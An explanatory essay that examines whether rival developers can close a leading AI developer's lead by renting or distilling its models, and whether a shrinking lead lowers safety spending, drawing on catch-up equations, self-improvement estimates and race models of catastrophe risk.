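# Can rivals catch up by using a leading developer's AI, and what does that do to spending on safety?

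## The question and the terms it needs

Companies that develop advanced AI sell access to it, and their customers can include competitors trying to build something better. If the AI can do much of the work of AI research, a competitor can use it to partly catch up with the seller. The seller may then spend less on making its models safe, since safety work takes money and time that a competitor might not spend. The leader is the developer with the most capable model at a given time. A follower is any developer behind it, in the same country or abroad, whether it keeps its models private or publishes them.

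In the February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI developer, how companies like his would ever make a profit. Amodei expected the industry to settle at three or perhaps four firms, as cloud computing has. A new entrant would have to invest about $100 billion and bet that it could match the existing firms' skills, and its arrival would lower the profit margins that attracted it. He acknowledged that this forecast could fail if AI models can produce AI models, because that ability could spread through the economy and leave no firm protected from competitors. He expected this to happen well after very powerful AI arrives, and thought it would erode firms' advantages in every industry at once rather than in AI in particular.

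Patel thought AI might be more exposed than other industries because AI research depends heavily on raw intellect, which would become abundant, and because few technologies today spread as fast as improvements in AI algorithms. Amodei replied that coding was moving fast but some other parts of AI research were not. He did not say which parts.

Earlier in the conversation, Patel had asked why the top developers kept overtaking one another every few months if having the best coding model was such an advantage. Amodei put the overall speed-up from coding models at perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% six months before, so until recently it had been too small to matter. He added that Anthropic was "not perfectly good" at preventing other developers from using its models internally. By his account, rivals were already using the leader's tools, and this was one reason nobody had pulled ahead.

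### The country of geniuses

The "very powerful AI" in that exchange has a fairly exact definition in Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. It is a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including programming and mathematics. It can use a computer in every way a remote worker can. It completes tasks lasting hours, days or weeks by itself, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can operate laboratory equipment and robots through a computer. The chips that trained it can run millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, and the copies can work separately or as a team. Amodei sums this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

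Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), repeats the definition and asks the reader to picture 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel laureate. He told Patel a few weeks later that no such system existed yet. A follower can benefit before one does. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, reports that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about summer 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI. If a model that falls short of the definition already speeds up its owner's research, it can also speed up the research of anyone who rents it.

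### What a rented AI supplies

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition between the United States and China, names four inputs to a frontier model: computing power ("compute"), talent, data and algorithms. It ranks compute first, arguing that the other three are useless without enough of it. A rival that rents access to a leading developer's AI gets much more of some of these inputs than of others.

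The rented model most obviously supplies skilled labour, and it can also generate data. Its contribution to methods is more doubtful. It can work through the published literature and propose new ideas, but finding out which ideas work takes experiments, and those need chips. The important quantity here is research compute, meaning the chips and running time that a developer uses for experiments and training instead of for serving customers. The rented model runs on the leader's chips, so the follower doesn't need chips to run such a model itself, but it still needs them to train its own.

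Amodei illustrates this with an air force, which needs both planes and pilots, so more pilots help little once the planes run out. He proposes asking in the same way how much extra intelligence helps when data are missing or the outside world can respond only so fast. In AI development, the limiting input is mostly chips. Anthropic argues that better algorithms multiply compute and cannot replace it, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find more improvements. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, since it competes with Chinese developers and wants governments to restrict their supply of chips. The best reply is that more intelligence can get more out of a fixed supply of chips, through faster code or better-chosen experiments.

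A follower can put the leader's model to work in three ways.

- **As a researcher.** The follower gives the model an open problem and has it read the literature, propose an experiment, design it and interpret the result. The product is knowledge about how to build models.
- **As a programmer.** The model writes and repairs the code that prepares data, runs training and gets the most out of the chips. Amodei told Patel that some Anthropic engineers now leave to Claude, the company's model, low-level chip code that they used to write themselves.
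- **As a labeller or teacher.** In AI labelling, a model does work that people would otherwise do: it grades, ranks or annotates training examples, or writes them. Where the follower trains its own model on the outputs of the other, usually stronger, one, the practice has the name distillation.

If a follower uses the leader's AI to do research or write code and then loses access, it keeps the finished work but can't get any more. If it trains its own model to imitate the leader's AI, some of the leader's ability stays in that model after the leader closes the account. But a model trained only to imitate another has no obvious way to surpass it, whereas an AI that is good at research might find something the leader has missed.

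All three are forms of diffusion, the passage of methods and knowledge from leader to follower. Diffusion also runs through published papers and through staff who change employers, and it would go on if every developer stopped selling access tomorrow. (Amodei mostly uses the word for something else, the speed at which ordinary businesses take up AI.)

A follower that opens an account with a leading developer in its own name and does what the contract allows is an ordinary customer. One that hides its identity, or uses the outputs for a purpose the seller forbids, is breaking the terms of service. Anthropic accuses developers in China of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models, and also of using those models as tools in their own research. It asks lawmakers to clarify that the harvesting is illegal, which suggests that existing law leaves some doubt.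 The code a model writes is just as useful to a customer with a false name, but that customer has to spread its requests over many accounts and may lose them at any time, which limits how far it can rely on the model for long projects. The developer of an open-weight model cannot cut off users by closing their accounts, because anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run them.

The leader has the same model, and can usually use it before outsiders can buy it. A developer's use of a model in its own work is called internal deployment. Renting the AI may make a follower faster, but the follower closes the gap only if it gains more speed from the AI than the leader does, or if it was already moving faster than the leader before the AI added to its speed.

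A leading developer has a financial reason to sell access even to rivals. Speaking to Patel about the industry's finances in general, Amodei said that a developer that put all its compute into training would have no revenue, and so could not raise money or buy the next year's chips. For illustration, he supposed that half of a developer's compute goes to training and half to customers, and he noted that research gets less compute when demand is higher than expected. A follower that buys access therefore uses some of the leader's chips this year and helps pay for more of them next year.

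### Gap, lag and catch-up time

"How far behind" can mean several things. The capability gap is the difference between the leader's and the follower's scores on one scale at one date. The lag is the time since the leader was at the follower's present level. Catch-up time is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present level if the leader stopped.

Suppose that the leader scores 100 on a test today and has gained one point a month over the past year. The follower scores 88 and gains one and a half points a month. The gap is 12 points, and the lag is 12 months because the leader scored 88 a year ago. The follower would need eight months to reach 100. If the leader kept gaining one point a month, the follower would close the gap by only half a point a month and would need two years to catch up.

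Now suppose the leader doubles its pace to two points a month for the coming year, while the follower stays at one and a half.

| | Today | A year later |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 100 | 124 |
| Follower's score | 88 | 106 |
| Capability gap | 12 points | 18 points |
| Lag | 12 months | 9 months |
| Catch-up time | 8 months | 12 months |

The gap has widened, but the lag has shrunk, because the leader passed 106 only nine months earlier. The follower is catching up if measured by the lag, but falling behind if measured by either of the other two rows. This can easily happen when progress speeds up, so a claim that rivals are "catching up" means little unless it specifies which quantity it refers to.

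Catch-up time is probably the most useful of the three for safety, because it measures how long the leader could pause, for instance to test a model, before a rival caught up, assuming the rival kept its pace. A rival that relies partly on the leader's outputs might slow down, because it would have less and less to learn from a model it had nearly matched.

### Safety investment, and the two links

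Safety investment is the staff, compute and money that a developer devotes to making its models safe, and the delay it accepts to do so. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would use extra time for more careful operations, more testing, and more work on alignment (getting a model to act on human values) and interpretability (finding out what happens inside it). Amodei distinguishes investing in risk prevention from slowing down so that prevention can keep up. The definition includes both because a developer under pressure could keep its safety staff but cut their time from eight weeks to two.

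Total safety spending can also mislead, because it can rise while falling as a share of revenue. According to figures Amodei gave Patel, Anthropic's revenue grew from $100 million in 2023 to $1 billion in 2024 and $9–10 billion in 2025. If a developer's revenue grew tenfold in a year, it could triple its safety budget and the share of revenue spent on safety would still fall by 70%.

The concern about selling powerful AI to rivals has two links:

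1. Deployment helps followers to catch up.
2. A shorter or less secure lead lowers the leader's safety investment.

Either claim can be false while the other is true. The first is false if followers' main constraint is compute, or if the leader gets at least as much out of its own model as they do. In that case a close race might still erode safety, but the leader could not prevent it by refusing to sell access to its model. The second is false if safety spending depends mostly on something other than the lead, such as law, customers or the convictions of the people in charge. Followers might then catch up quickly without any effect on the leader's precautions.

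Anthropic asserts both links. It expects that closely matched American and Chinese developers would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and that governments would hesitate to impose rules for fear of falling behind. The paper offers this as a forecast. Its supporting figures describe how followers behave and don't show whether a leader would cut back on safety. For example, only 3 of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025.

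The "Race to the Top" that Amodei (2026) describes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* counts against the second link. He says that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He also says that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. These are a chief executive's claims about his own company, and he grants in the same essay that commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is "very real". He also grants that the responsible company has more influence on its rivals' practices when it is in front. His account therefore implies that a shrinking lead does some damage to safety, at least when the leader is the careful company. He accepts that being in front also has the drawback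 of accelerating the field.

Several kinds of evidence bear on the two links. Formal models work out what follows from stated assumptions. They are most useful for finding the assumption that decides the answer, but they cannot show whether it is true. Controlled tests can isolate what an AI adds to a research or coding task, though the task is usually much smaller than building a frontier model. Companies that publish figures on how much AI speeds up their own research are closest to the work, but they also choose the measure and have a product to sell. A developer that detects a campaign to harvest its model's outputs learns that somebody wanted them and roughly how many they took. It is much harder to observe how much those outputs improved the other side's model. Measured lags show how far behind followers are, but do not separate the effect of using the leader's AI from the effects of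 chips, papers and staff moves.

Most of that concerns the first link. For the second, the most direct evidence is how developers handled testing, staffing and release dates in 2025 and 2026 while rivals were close behind. Their motives are hard to determine, because a developer that drops a safeguard may be responding to a competitor or may have decided that the safeguard did not work.

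## Models of how fast a follower catches up

A follower progresses partly through its own research and partly by learning from the leader. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Li Gan, 2026) describes both with one equation. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks how long two rival powers could keep an agreement to pause AI development before one of them would gain by secretly breaking it. The answer depends on the catch-up time, which is how long a follower needs to reach a leader that has stopped. His leader and follower are countries, but the equation applies equally well to two companies.

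### The follower equation

Gan measures capability on an index. At 0 an AI can do machine learning engineering without human help, and at 1 it surpasses human scientists in every field. The leader starts at 0 and needs 18 months at full speed to reach 1. It accelerates along the way because better AI speeds up research, so the first half of the index takes about 15 months and the second half about three. The follower advances according to this equation:

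dB/dt = a × e^(γt) × φ(B)/φ(0) + δ × (F − B)

The left side is the follower's monthly progress on the index. On the right, the follower's own research comes before the plus sign and diffusion after it. The symbols have these meanings:

- **B** and **F** are the capabilities of the follower and the leader. The capability gap, G, is F − B.
- **t** is the number of months since the start.
- **a** is the speed of the follower's own research at the start, if its AI were at level 0.
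- **γ** (gamma) is the monthly growth rate of its research capacity. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that a developer needs four times the research compute to go twice as fast. Research capacity therefore doubles every 12 months, which makes γ 0.0578.
- **φ** (phi) is how productive research is with an AI of a given capability. Gan assumes that it rises tenfold between 0 and 1, so φ(B)/φ(0) equals 10 to the power of B.
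- **δ** (delta) is the fraction of the gap that diffusion closes each month. If the follower overtakes the leader, diffusion stops.

Diffusion is fast when the follower is far behind and slows to zero as it catches up. The follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research, which may be slow, so a leader that stops advancing can stay ahead for longer than the follower's initial lag in time.

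Gan chose the numbers to fit a scenario in which the follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. Both figures rest on judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which proposed a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of roughly 12 months. To match them, the follower must start at −0.0585 on the index, diffusion must close 10.6% of the gap each month, and the parameter *a* must be about 0.0016. Diffusion then supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress, though nobody has measured this share. Gan says these numbers describe a scenario and are not estimates of what any country can do.

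That percentage is also sensitive to the inputs. In a simpler version, where the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, Gan keeps the catch-up time at 12 months and varies the lag. Diffusion accounts for 94% of progress with a lag of four months, 80% with six and 58% with eight. If a follower's catch-up time is much longer than its lag, its own research must be slow, so most of its earlier progress must have come from the leader.

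Gan also keeps the lag at six months and varies how much the follower relies on diffusion. The compute column below converts his research speeds to compute, using his assumption that four times the compute doubles research speed.

| Share of initial progress from diffusion | Own research speed relative to the leader's | Equivalent share of the leader's compute | Catch-up time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 2% | 12.0 months |
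| 61% | 0.27 | 7% | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 18% | 7.6 months |
| 0% | 0.71 | 50% | 6.0 months |

All four followers are six months behind, but the one that relies on its own research takes half as long to catch a halted leader as the one that relies mostly on diffusion. A leader therefore can't tell from the lag alone how long it can stop before a follower catches up.

Gan's main scenario may assume too weak a follower. Anthropic cites an estimate that if the United States tightened its chip restrictions, it would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. China would still have about 9% of the American total, well above the 2% in the top row. A follower with 9% that used its chips as effectively as the leader would catch up in roughly nine months.

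### What faster research is worth to a follower

A rented AI could speed up the follower's own research, which raises a. If the quality of the follower's AI stayed constant while it caught up with a halted leader, Gan's equation would have a simple solution for the catch-up time T (he doesn't print it, but it follows directly):

T = ln(1 + G(δ + γ)/a) / (δ + γ)

In Gan's scenario, the gap G is 0.0585, δ is 0.106 and γ is 0.0578, so δ + γ is 0.1638. The follower's AI starts slightly below 0 and improves to 0, so a averages about 0.0015 over the catch-up. This makes (δ + γ)G/a equal to 6.39. The catch-up time is then ln(1 + 6.39)/0.1638, or about 12 months, close to the 12.0 months in Gan's full model.

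Suppose a rented AI doubles the follower's own research, so a is 0.003. The catch-up time falls to about 8.7 months. It falls to 5.8 months if the AI multiplies the follower's research by four, and to 3.0 months if it multiplies it by ten. Doubling the research cuts the time by less than half because the follower still gets much of its progress from diffusion, which hasn't changed.

The follower could instead raise δ by learning more from the rented AI's outputs. Doubling δ cuts the catch-up time to about 9.1 months, nearly as large a reduction as doubling the follower's own research would bring. Gan also calculates that if the leader's side cut the follower's own research speed by a quarter, the catch-up time would rise from 12 months to 13.5. Halving the rate of diffusion would raise it to 14.9. He doesn't estimate what either restriction would cost or say whether it is feasible.

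### Research with the leader's AI

The doubling in that example is arbitrary. If we extend Gan's model in a way his paper does not, we can calculate the speed-up from the gap. In his model, the follower does research with its own AI, so its productivity depends on B. If it rented the leader's AI instead, its productivity would depend on F, and its own research would run faster by a factor of 10 to the power of the gap.

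The factor is only 1.14 at the initial gap of 0.0585, but about 3.2 at a gap of 0.5. Renting the leader's AI adds nothing when the two developers are level, and it helps most when the leader is far ahead, because the AI that the follower can rent is then much better than its own.

Renting the leader's AI makes a large difference to a follower that learns from the leader in no other way. Such a follower needs about 7% less research capacity to close the small gap with the rented AI than with its own, and about 47% less to close the gap of 0.5. The difference is much smaller in Gan's scenario, because diffusion also grows with the gap and already accounts for most of the catch-up. Renting would cut the catch-up time there from 12.0 months to 11.8, a saving of less than a week.

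Access to the leader's AI helps the follower somewhat more in a race where nobody stops. In a numerical solution of Gan's equations for such a race, the follower is at about 0.36 when the leader reaches 1, at month 18. The table compares this with a follower that uses the leader's AI throughout.

| When the leader reaches 1 | Follower uses its own AI | Follower uses the leader's AI |
|---|---|---|
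| Follower's capability | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Capability gap | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Lag | 4.9 months | 4.1 months |

Renting the leader's AI shortens the follower's lag by less than a month. In both columns, the gap has grown about tenfold since the start, even though the lag has fallen from six months. This can happen when progress speeds up.

The extension assumes that the leader sells its best AI and that the follower can buy as much as it needs. If the leader's best model is 0.5 ahead of the follower's but the best one on sale is only 0.2 ahead, the factor is 1.6 instead of 3.2. The extension may also double-count some of what the follower gains by using the leader's products, because Gan's diffusion already covers all knowledge that passes from leader to follower.

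### Why the leader may still pull away

A follower that rents the leader's AI still lacks the leader's research capacity. In Gan's scenario, even with identical AI, the follower would advance through its own research at only 13% of the leader's pace, so to keep pace it would have to get the rest of its progress from diffusion.

The leader also gets to use each model first. Suppose it puts each new model on sale three months after starting to use it internally. At month 3 of Gan's scenario, a follower renting the three-month-old model is about 9% less productive at research than the leader, which uses its newest one. The gap is more than a third by month 15 and 69% at month 18. It grows because the leader makes more and more progress in three months.

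This acceleration could become much stronger if AI takes over AI research entirely. In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) examine this case, assuming the number of chips stays fixed. AI could still improve through better software, which they define as everything except the chips, including training methods and data. Better software would let the same chips do more AI research, which would improve the software again. Diminishing returns work against this loop, because researchers make the easy discoveries first.

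Their toy example shows how the two forces work against each other. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half, and later doublings keep getting faster. If it takes six papers, they need three months, and progress slows down. The dividing line is four papers, because when each doubling takes twice as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in the same time.

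Eth and Davidson express this as r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, continues at a steady exponential rate if r is exactly 1, and slows if r is below 1.

Suppose a follower starts the same process six months after the leader. In the slowing version of the toy example, the leader has doubled its software twice by then and can run four AI researchers to the follower's one. In the accelerating version, the leader can run 16, and a month later 128, while the follower still has one. The example leaves out all physical limits, but it shows how a lag of a few months could become a very large capability gap.

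The evidence on r is thin. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimated it from the history of several kinds of software. For image recognition, which Eth and Davidson find most relevant, the central estimate is 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Central estimates for other areas run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson raise the figure because these data cover gains in efficiency but mostly leave out gains in what AI can do. Their best guess is about 1 to 4 before allowing for a shortage of compute. After allowing for that shortage, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate 0.5 to 2 in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, which they call a rough research note. They put the chance that the software loop alone would accelerate at about 50%.

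Even if r were below 1, and there were no runaway loop, the leader could stay well ahead for a year or more. If software doubled in the first month after full automation and r were 0.7, each doubling would take 35% longer than the last, but software would still improve about 30-fold in just under a year. Eth and Davidson compare this very roughly with the current yearly rate of improvement from software and hardware together.

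### Chips or researchers

These estimates of r come from a period when researchers' compute grew every year. If most of the discoveries depended on that extra compute, r would be much lower with a fixed number of chips, and a large supply of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for experiments to finish.

Eth and Davidson reply that better software also reduces the computing power that experiments need. If software improved enough to train a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. They acknowledge that as the best models grow, researchers may learn less about them from experiments on small models, and so may need to keep running large experiments.

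Anthropic thinks compute matters more, arguing that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". It expects this effect to strengthen as AI does more of the research, and believes American developers could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. But it also describes how Chinese developers might nearly catch up by then, partly by continuing to use American AI for research. These claims are compatible only if rented AI can make up for much of a chip shortage. Anthropic proposes restricting both chips and access to models, so its policy doesn't depend on which matters more.

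The best test would be to give research teams different amounts of labour and compute and measure their progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) propose this in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* but note that it would be expensive. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu earlier tried to estimate how well researchers and chips could replace each other, using changes in their relative cost. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe the findings as inconclusive.

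They also point to evidence that better methods help large developers more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that improvements in methods reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 2.5 a year at the scale of the largest models, but only 1.5 at small scale. If that is right, a follower with few chips gains less from a discovery even when it learns exactly how the leader made it. This would weaken both diffusion and the follower's own research.

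A shortage of compute affects both sides, though. If compute for experiments limits progress, the leader's AI can't speed up the leader's research much either, so the feedback loop is weak. The lead would then depend mainly on who has more chips, and access to the leader's AI would matter little. If skilled labour is the limit, rented AI gives the follower what it lacks, but the leader's feedback loop can also be at its strongest. The worst case for the follower is probably in between, where chips limit the follower but the leader has enough to keep its AI researchers busy.

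### How close the loop is to sustaining itself

Cunningham and colleagues examined whether AI already speeds up AI research enough for progress to accelerate without growth in human labour or compute. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score.

A 1% increase in research effort improves the efficiency of training methods by about 1% over the long run, since both have been growing about threefold a year. They estimate that this improvement adds about 0.065 points to the score of the resulting AI. The loop therefore sustains itself only if those 0.065 points raise research effort by more than 1%, which means each point must raise it by more than about 15%.

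The actual figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. More recently, Anthropic staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. Spreading that gain over 16 points gives about 9% a point. This is probably too high, because Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated the gain, and AI speeds up programmers more than it speeds up research as a whole. But 9% is an average over a period in which each extra point probably became more valuable, and Cunningham and colleagues don't rule out that the figure will soon pass 15%.

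The same figure, 9% a point, gives a rough check on the value of renting. A follower that switched from its own AI to one scoring two points higher would gain about 19% in research effort. With an AI ten points higher, it would have about 2.4 times as much. As in the extension of Gan's model, access is worth much more to a distant rival than to a close one. Both calculations assume, without testing it, that the benefit of better AI compounds with each point.

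Even if the loop sustained itself for a time, it could stall. AI may be much better at some parts of the research than at others, and the parts it can't improve would hold back the rest. Some improvements also have a limit. For example, a program that already gets half of a chip's maximum performance can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such uneven progress to produce growth spurts. A follower would fall behind during a spurt and could recover afterwards if the leader's methods spread. Cunningham and colleagues warn that a self-sustaining acceleration could open large gaps in capability and power even between developers with only slightly different technical skills. Their equations describe a single developer, so this warning is a judgment and not a result of the model.

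### When renting narrows the lead

In the extended version of Gan's model, the follower's own research moves at a fixed fraction, k, of the leader's speed when both use the same AI. If the leader advances by v each month, the follower advances by k × v from research plus δ × G from diffusion. The gap narrows when this total exceeds v.

The leader therefore keeps widening the gap only if it advances by more than a certain percentage of the gap each month. The table gives that percentage at a gap of 0.5, with diffusion as in Gan's scenario. A higher percentage is better for the follower, because the leader has to move faster to pull away.

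| Follower's research compute, as a share of the leader's | Follower uses its own AI | Follower uses the leader's AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 12% |
| 9% | 12% | 15% |
| 50% | 14% | 36% |

Renting the leader's AI hardly helps a follower with very few chips, but it greatly helps one with half the leader's compute. At month 15 in Gan's scenario, the leader gains about 0.09 points a month, or 18% of a gap of 0.5. At that moment, a follower with half the compute would fall further behind using its own AI but would gain ground using the leader's. The rivals that benefit most from a leader's AI are therefore likely to be other large developers with plenty of chips but a worse model.

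This assumes that AI and chips contribute to research in the way Gan supposes, and that the leader sells its best model as soon as it has one. Under those conditions, deployed AI narrows the lead when the follower has enough chips to test what the AI proposes and the leader's progress is fairly slow. The leader might be slow because the easy discoveries have run out, because a spurt has ended, or because it has paused for safety reasons. A pause is the most favourable case for the follower, since its own research continues while the leader's rate of progress, v, falls to zero.

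Even if the leader deploys its AI, its lead widens when it keeps its best models to itself for months during rapid progress, or when it has many times more compute for experiments. The lead would widen fastest if r were above 1 and the leader entered the feedback loop first. A follower that rented the leader's AI would gain some of that acceleration, limited by what the leader chose to sell.

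## Models and an experiment on safety spending in a race

Rivals may narrow a developer's lead by renting its AI, but this reduces safety only if the developer responds by taking less care. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presents an early formal version of this argument. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, describes the 2016 model as a static game, in which developers decide only once and the incentive to finish first can lead them to sacrifice safety.

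### How a lead pays for safety

A game of this kind, made up for illustration, has two developers. Each picks a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI causes no disaster if it wins the race. Safety slows a developer down, so its final score is its capability minus its safety level. The higher score wins, and the leader wins a tie. If the winner's AI causes no disaster, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0.5, because the loser would rather have won but still benefits from safe AI. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

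Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead in capability and chooses a safety level of 0.6. The follower can win by choosing just under 0.4, which is worth almost 0.4 to it, whereas losing is worth half of 0.6, or 0.3. It therefore cuts its safety, and the leader must do the same to stay ahead. The undercutting stops when the leader reaches 0.4, because the follower could then win only by choosing just under 0.2, which is worth slightly less than the 0.2 it gets by losing. The probability of disaster is then 60%.

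In general, the highest safety level the leader can keep is its lead divided by the part of the winner's reward that the loser does not get, up to 1.

| Leader's advantage in capability | Loser gets nothing | Loser gets half | Loser gets three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

A leader that is far enough ahead can lose part of its lead without giving up any safety. Once the lead falls below that threshold, halving it halves the safety level. The fear of losing matters as much as the size of the lead, so a developer that would be nearly as happy to see its rival win can be careful even with a small lead.

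Both developers in this game know exactly how far apart they are, but real developers have to guess. Fudenberg and Koh mention a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager on how incomplete information about rivals' capabilities affects investment in safety. It could raise or lower that investment. Suppose the true lead is 0.2 and the loser gets half, but the leader believes its lead is only 0.1. It then chooses a safety level of 0.2 instead of 0.4, which raises the probability of disaster from 60% to 80%, even though it would still have won at 0.4.

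If the leader instead overestimates its lead as 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.8. A follower that foresees this wins with a safety level just under 0.6, and the winning AI is safer than it would have been if the leader had known its real lead. A developer that sells its AI to rivals can rarely tell how much it is helping them. If it fears that it is helping them a lot, it may cut safety even when the real help is small.

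### Racing for a prize

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, studies how fast developers choose to go. He uses the same capability index as in his catch-up model, running from 0 to 1. Three developers start level. Each gives 5% of its compute to safety research and chooses a constant share for capability research, and customers get the rest. Each developer maximises this payoff:

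payoff = e^(−H) × e^(−rT) × (B + pΠ)

- **H** is the cumulative hazard, averaged over the three developers. A catastrophe at any one of them destroys the payoffs of all, and e^(−H) is the probability of avoiding it.
- **T** is the number of months the developer takes to reach 1, and **r** is the discount rate, 0.25% a month.
- **B** is what the developer is worth without the prize.
- **Π** is the prize for commercial leadership. Gan sets it at three times B, which makes it half the industry's total value.
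- **p** is the developer's probability of winning the prize. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins with a probability of 55%, compared with a third if all are level.

The hazard comes partly from having a capable model in use and partly from training a stronger one. Safety research builds knowledge that reduces both, and a year of research cuts all later hazard by 64%. Delay therefore gives this knowledge time to grow but prolongs exposure to the hazard. Gan takes a 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from the AI Futures Project's judgments and treats it as the upper end of a range.

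He then calculates how much a month of delay must reduce the hazard before a developer accepts it. The delay lowers the developer's payoff by 0.25% through discounting and by another 2.5% through worse odds of winning the prize. A developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the hazard that all three would remove together, so it accepts the delay only if a delay by all three would cut the cumulative hazard by three times 2.75%, or about 8.3 percentage points. Under a common rule that delays everyone equally, no developer's odds change and each benefits from the whole reduction, so a cut of 0.25 percentage points is enough.

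| | Compute for capability research | Months to reach 1 | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Three developers, prize unrelated to speed | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 | 47% |
| Two developers racing | 11% | 27.7 | 53% |
| Four or five developers racing | 95% | 14.6 | 81% |

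The common rule maximises the developers' own joint payoff, so they would all prefer it to the race, but no developer can achieve its result alone. If one developer cuts its research to 0.06%, its two rivals slow down too, but only from 50% to 35%, and the probability of catastrophe falls to 57%. This fall is 27% of the reduction that the common rule achieves.

Because the developers in Gan's model start level, it cannot show directly what happens when a lead shrinks, but changing the number of developers gives an indirect answer. If rented AI brought a distant third developer level with two leaders, the probability of catastrophe would rise from 53% to 75%. Gan assumes that an extra developer adds no hazard of its own at a given speed. If it does, each developer may devote less compute to research as the field grows, but total risk still rises in the cases he calculates. According to Gan,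 *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) divides a fixed pool of resources among firms and finds that splitting the pool among more firms shifts resources towards speed. In Gan's model, by contrast, each newcomer brings its own compute.

Larger safety budgets reduce the risk of catastrophe less than slowing down does. If every developer must spend 25% of its compute on safety, the probability of catastrophe in the race falls from 75% to 53.6%. The developers respond by raising capability research to 75% of compute, which leaves none for serving customers. With the same safety share under a common rule, the probability is 4.1%. Gan therefore expects the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 to leave the race as fast as before, since it covers safety audits but not speed.

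However, he sets these safety shares himself instead of letting the developers choose them. Serving customers adds nothing to the payoff in his model, so a developer free to choose would move the compute it uses for customers into safety. The model therefore supports the claim that competition makes developers accept less delay, but it cannot test whether competition makes them cut their safety budgets.

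### Where the numbers fail

Nobody has measured how much a month's head start is worth. Gan chose the value that makes racing developers spend 50% of their compute on capability research. If a head start were worth half as much, they would spend 8% and the probability of catastrophe would be 49%. If it were worth twice as much, they would spend 95% and the probability would be 81%. As Gan acknowledges, his finding that the prize accounts for most of the pressure to race follows largely from his choice of 50%.

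The effect of removing the prize also depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between the race and the common rule. Removing it when each developer already counts all the hazard it causes closes only 39%. The average of the two figures is 65%, and it falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

For some inputs, such as a full-speed takeoff shorter than about 13 months, no value of a head start reproduces the 50% target. When the takeoff lasts 18 months, a month of delay at racing speed cuts the hazard by 10.8 points through extra knowledge and adds 2.6 points through longer exposure. When it lasts nine months, the figures are 11.0 and 6.4, so delay lowers the hazard much less. If Gan keeps the original value of a head start, developers then race at 95%.

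The fit also fails when the probability of catastrophe at full speed is below about 11.8%, because developers would then go faster than 50% even without a prize. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5 to 10%, though he argues that the probability for a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates. In both cases where the fit fails, his explanation of the assumed speed no longer holds, but the developers still race.

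### If every finding reached everyone

One of Gan's results goes against the idea that helping rivals makes a leader less careful. Suppose every developer publishes all its findings immediately, so that all three work from the same frontier. Nobody can get ahead, so the prize gives no reason to hurry. Each developer's research also exposes everyone to the same hazard. One developer's extra effort adds a third of the shared progress and a third of the shared hazard, so the developer makes the same trade-off between them as it would under a common rule. In the model, the industry then slows to the same 69 months.

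This means that the diffusion of powerful AI through sales can remove the motive for racing, because a developer has little reason to sacrifice safety for a lead it cannot keep. If diffusion were fast and complete enough, helping rivals catch up would increase spending on safety instead of reducing it.

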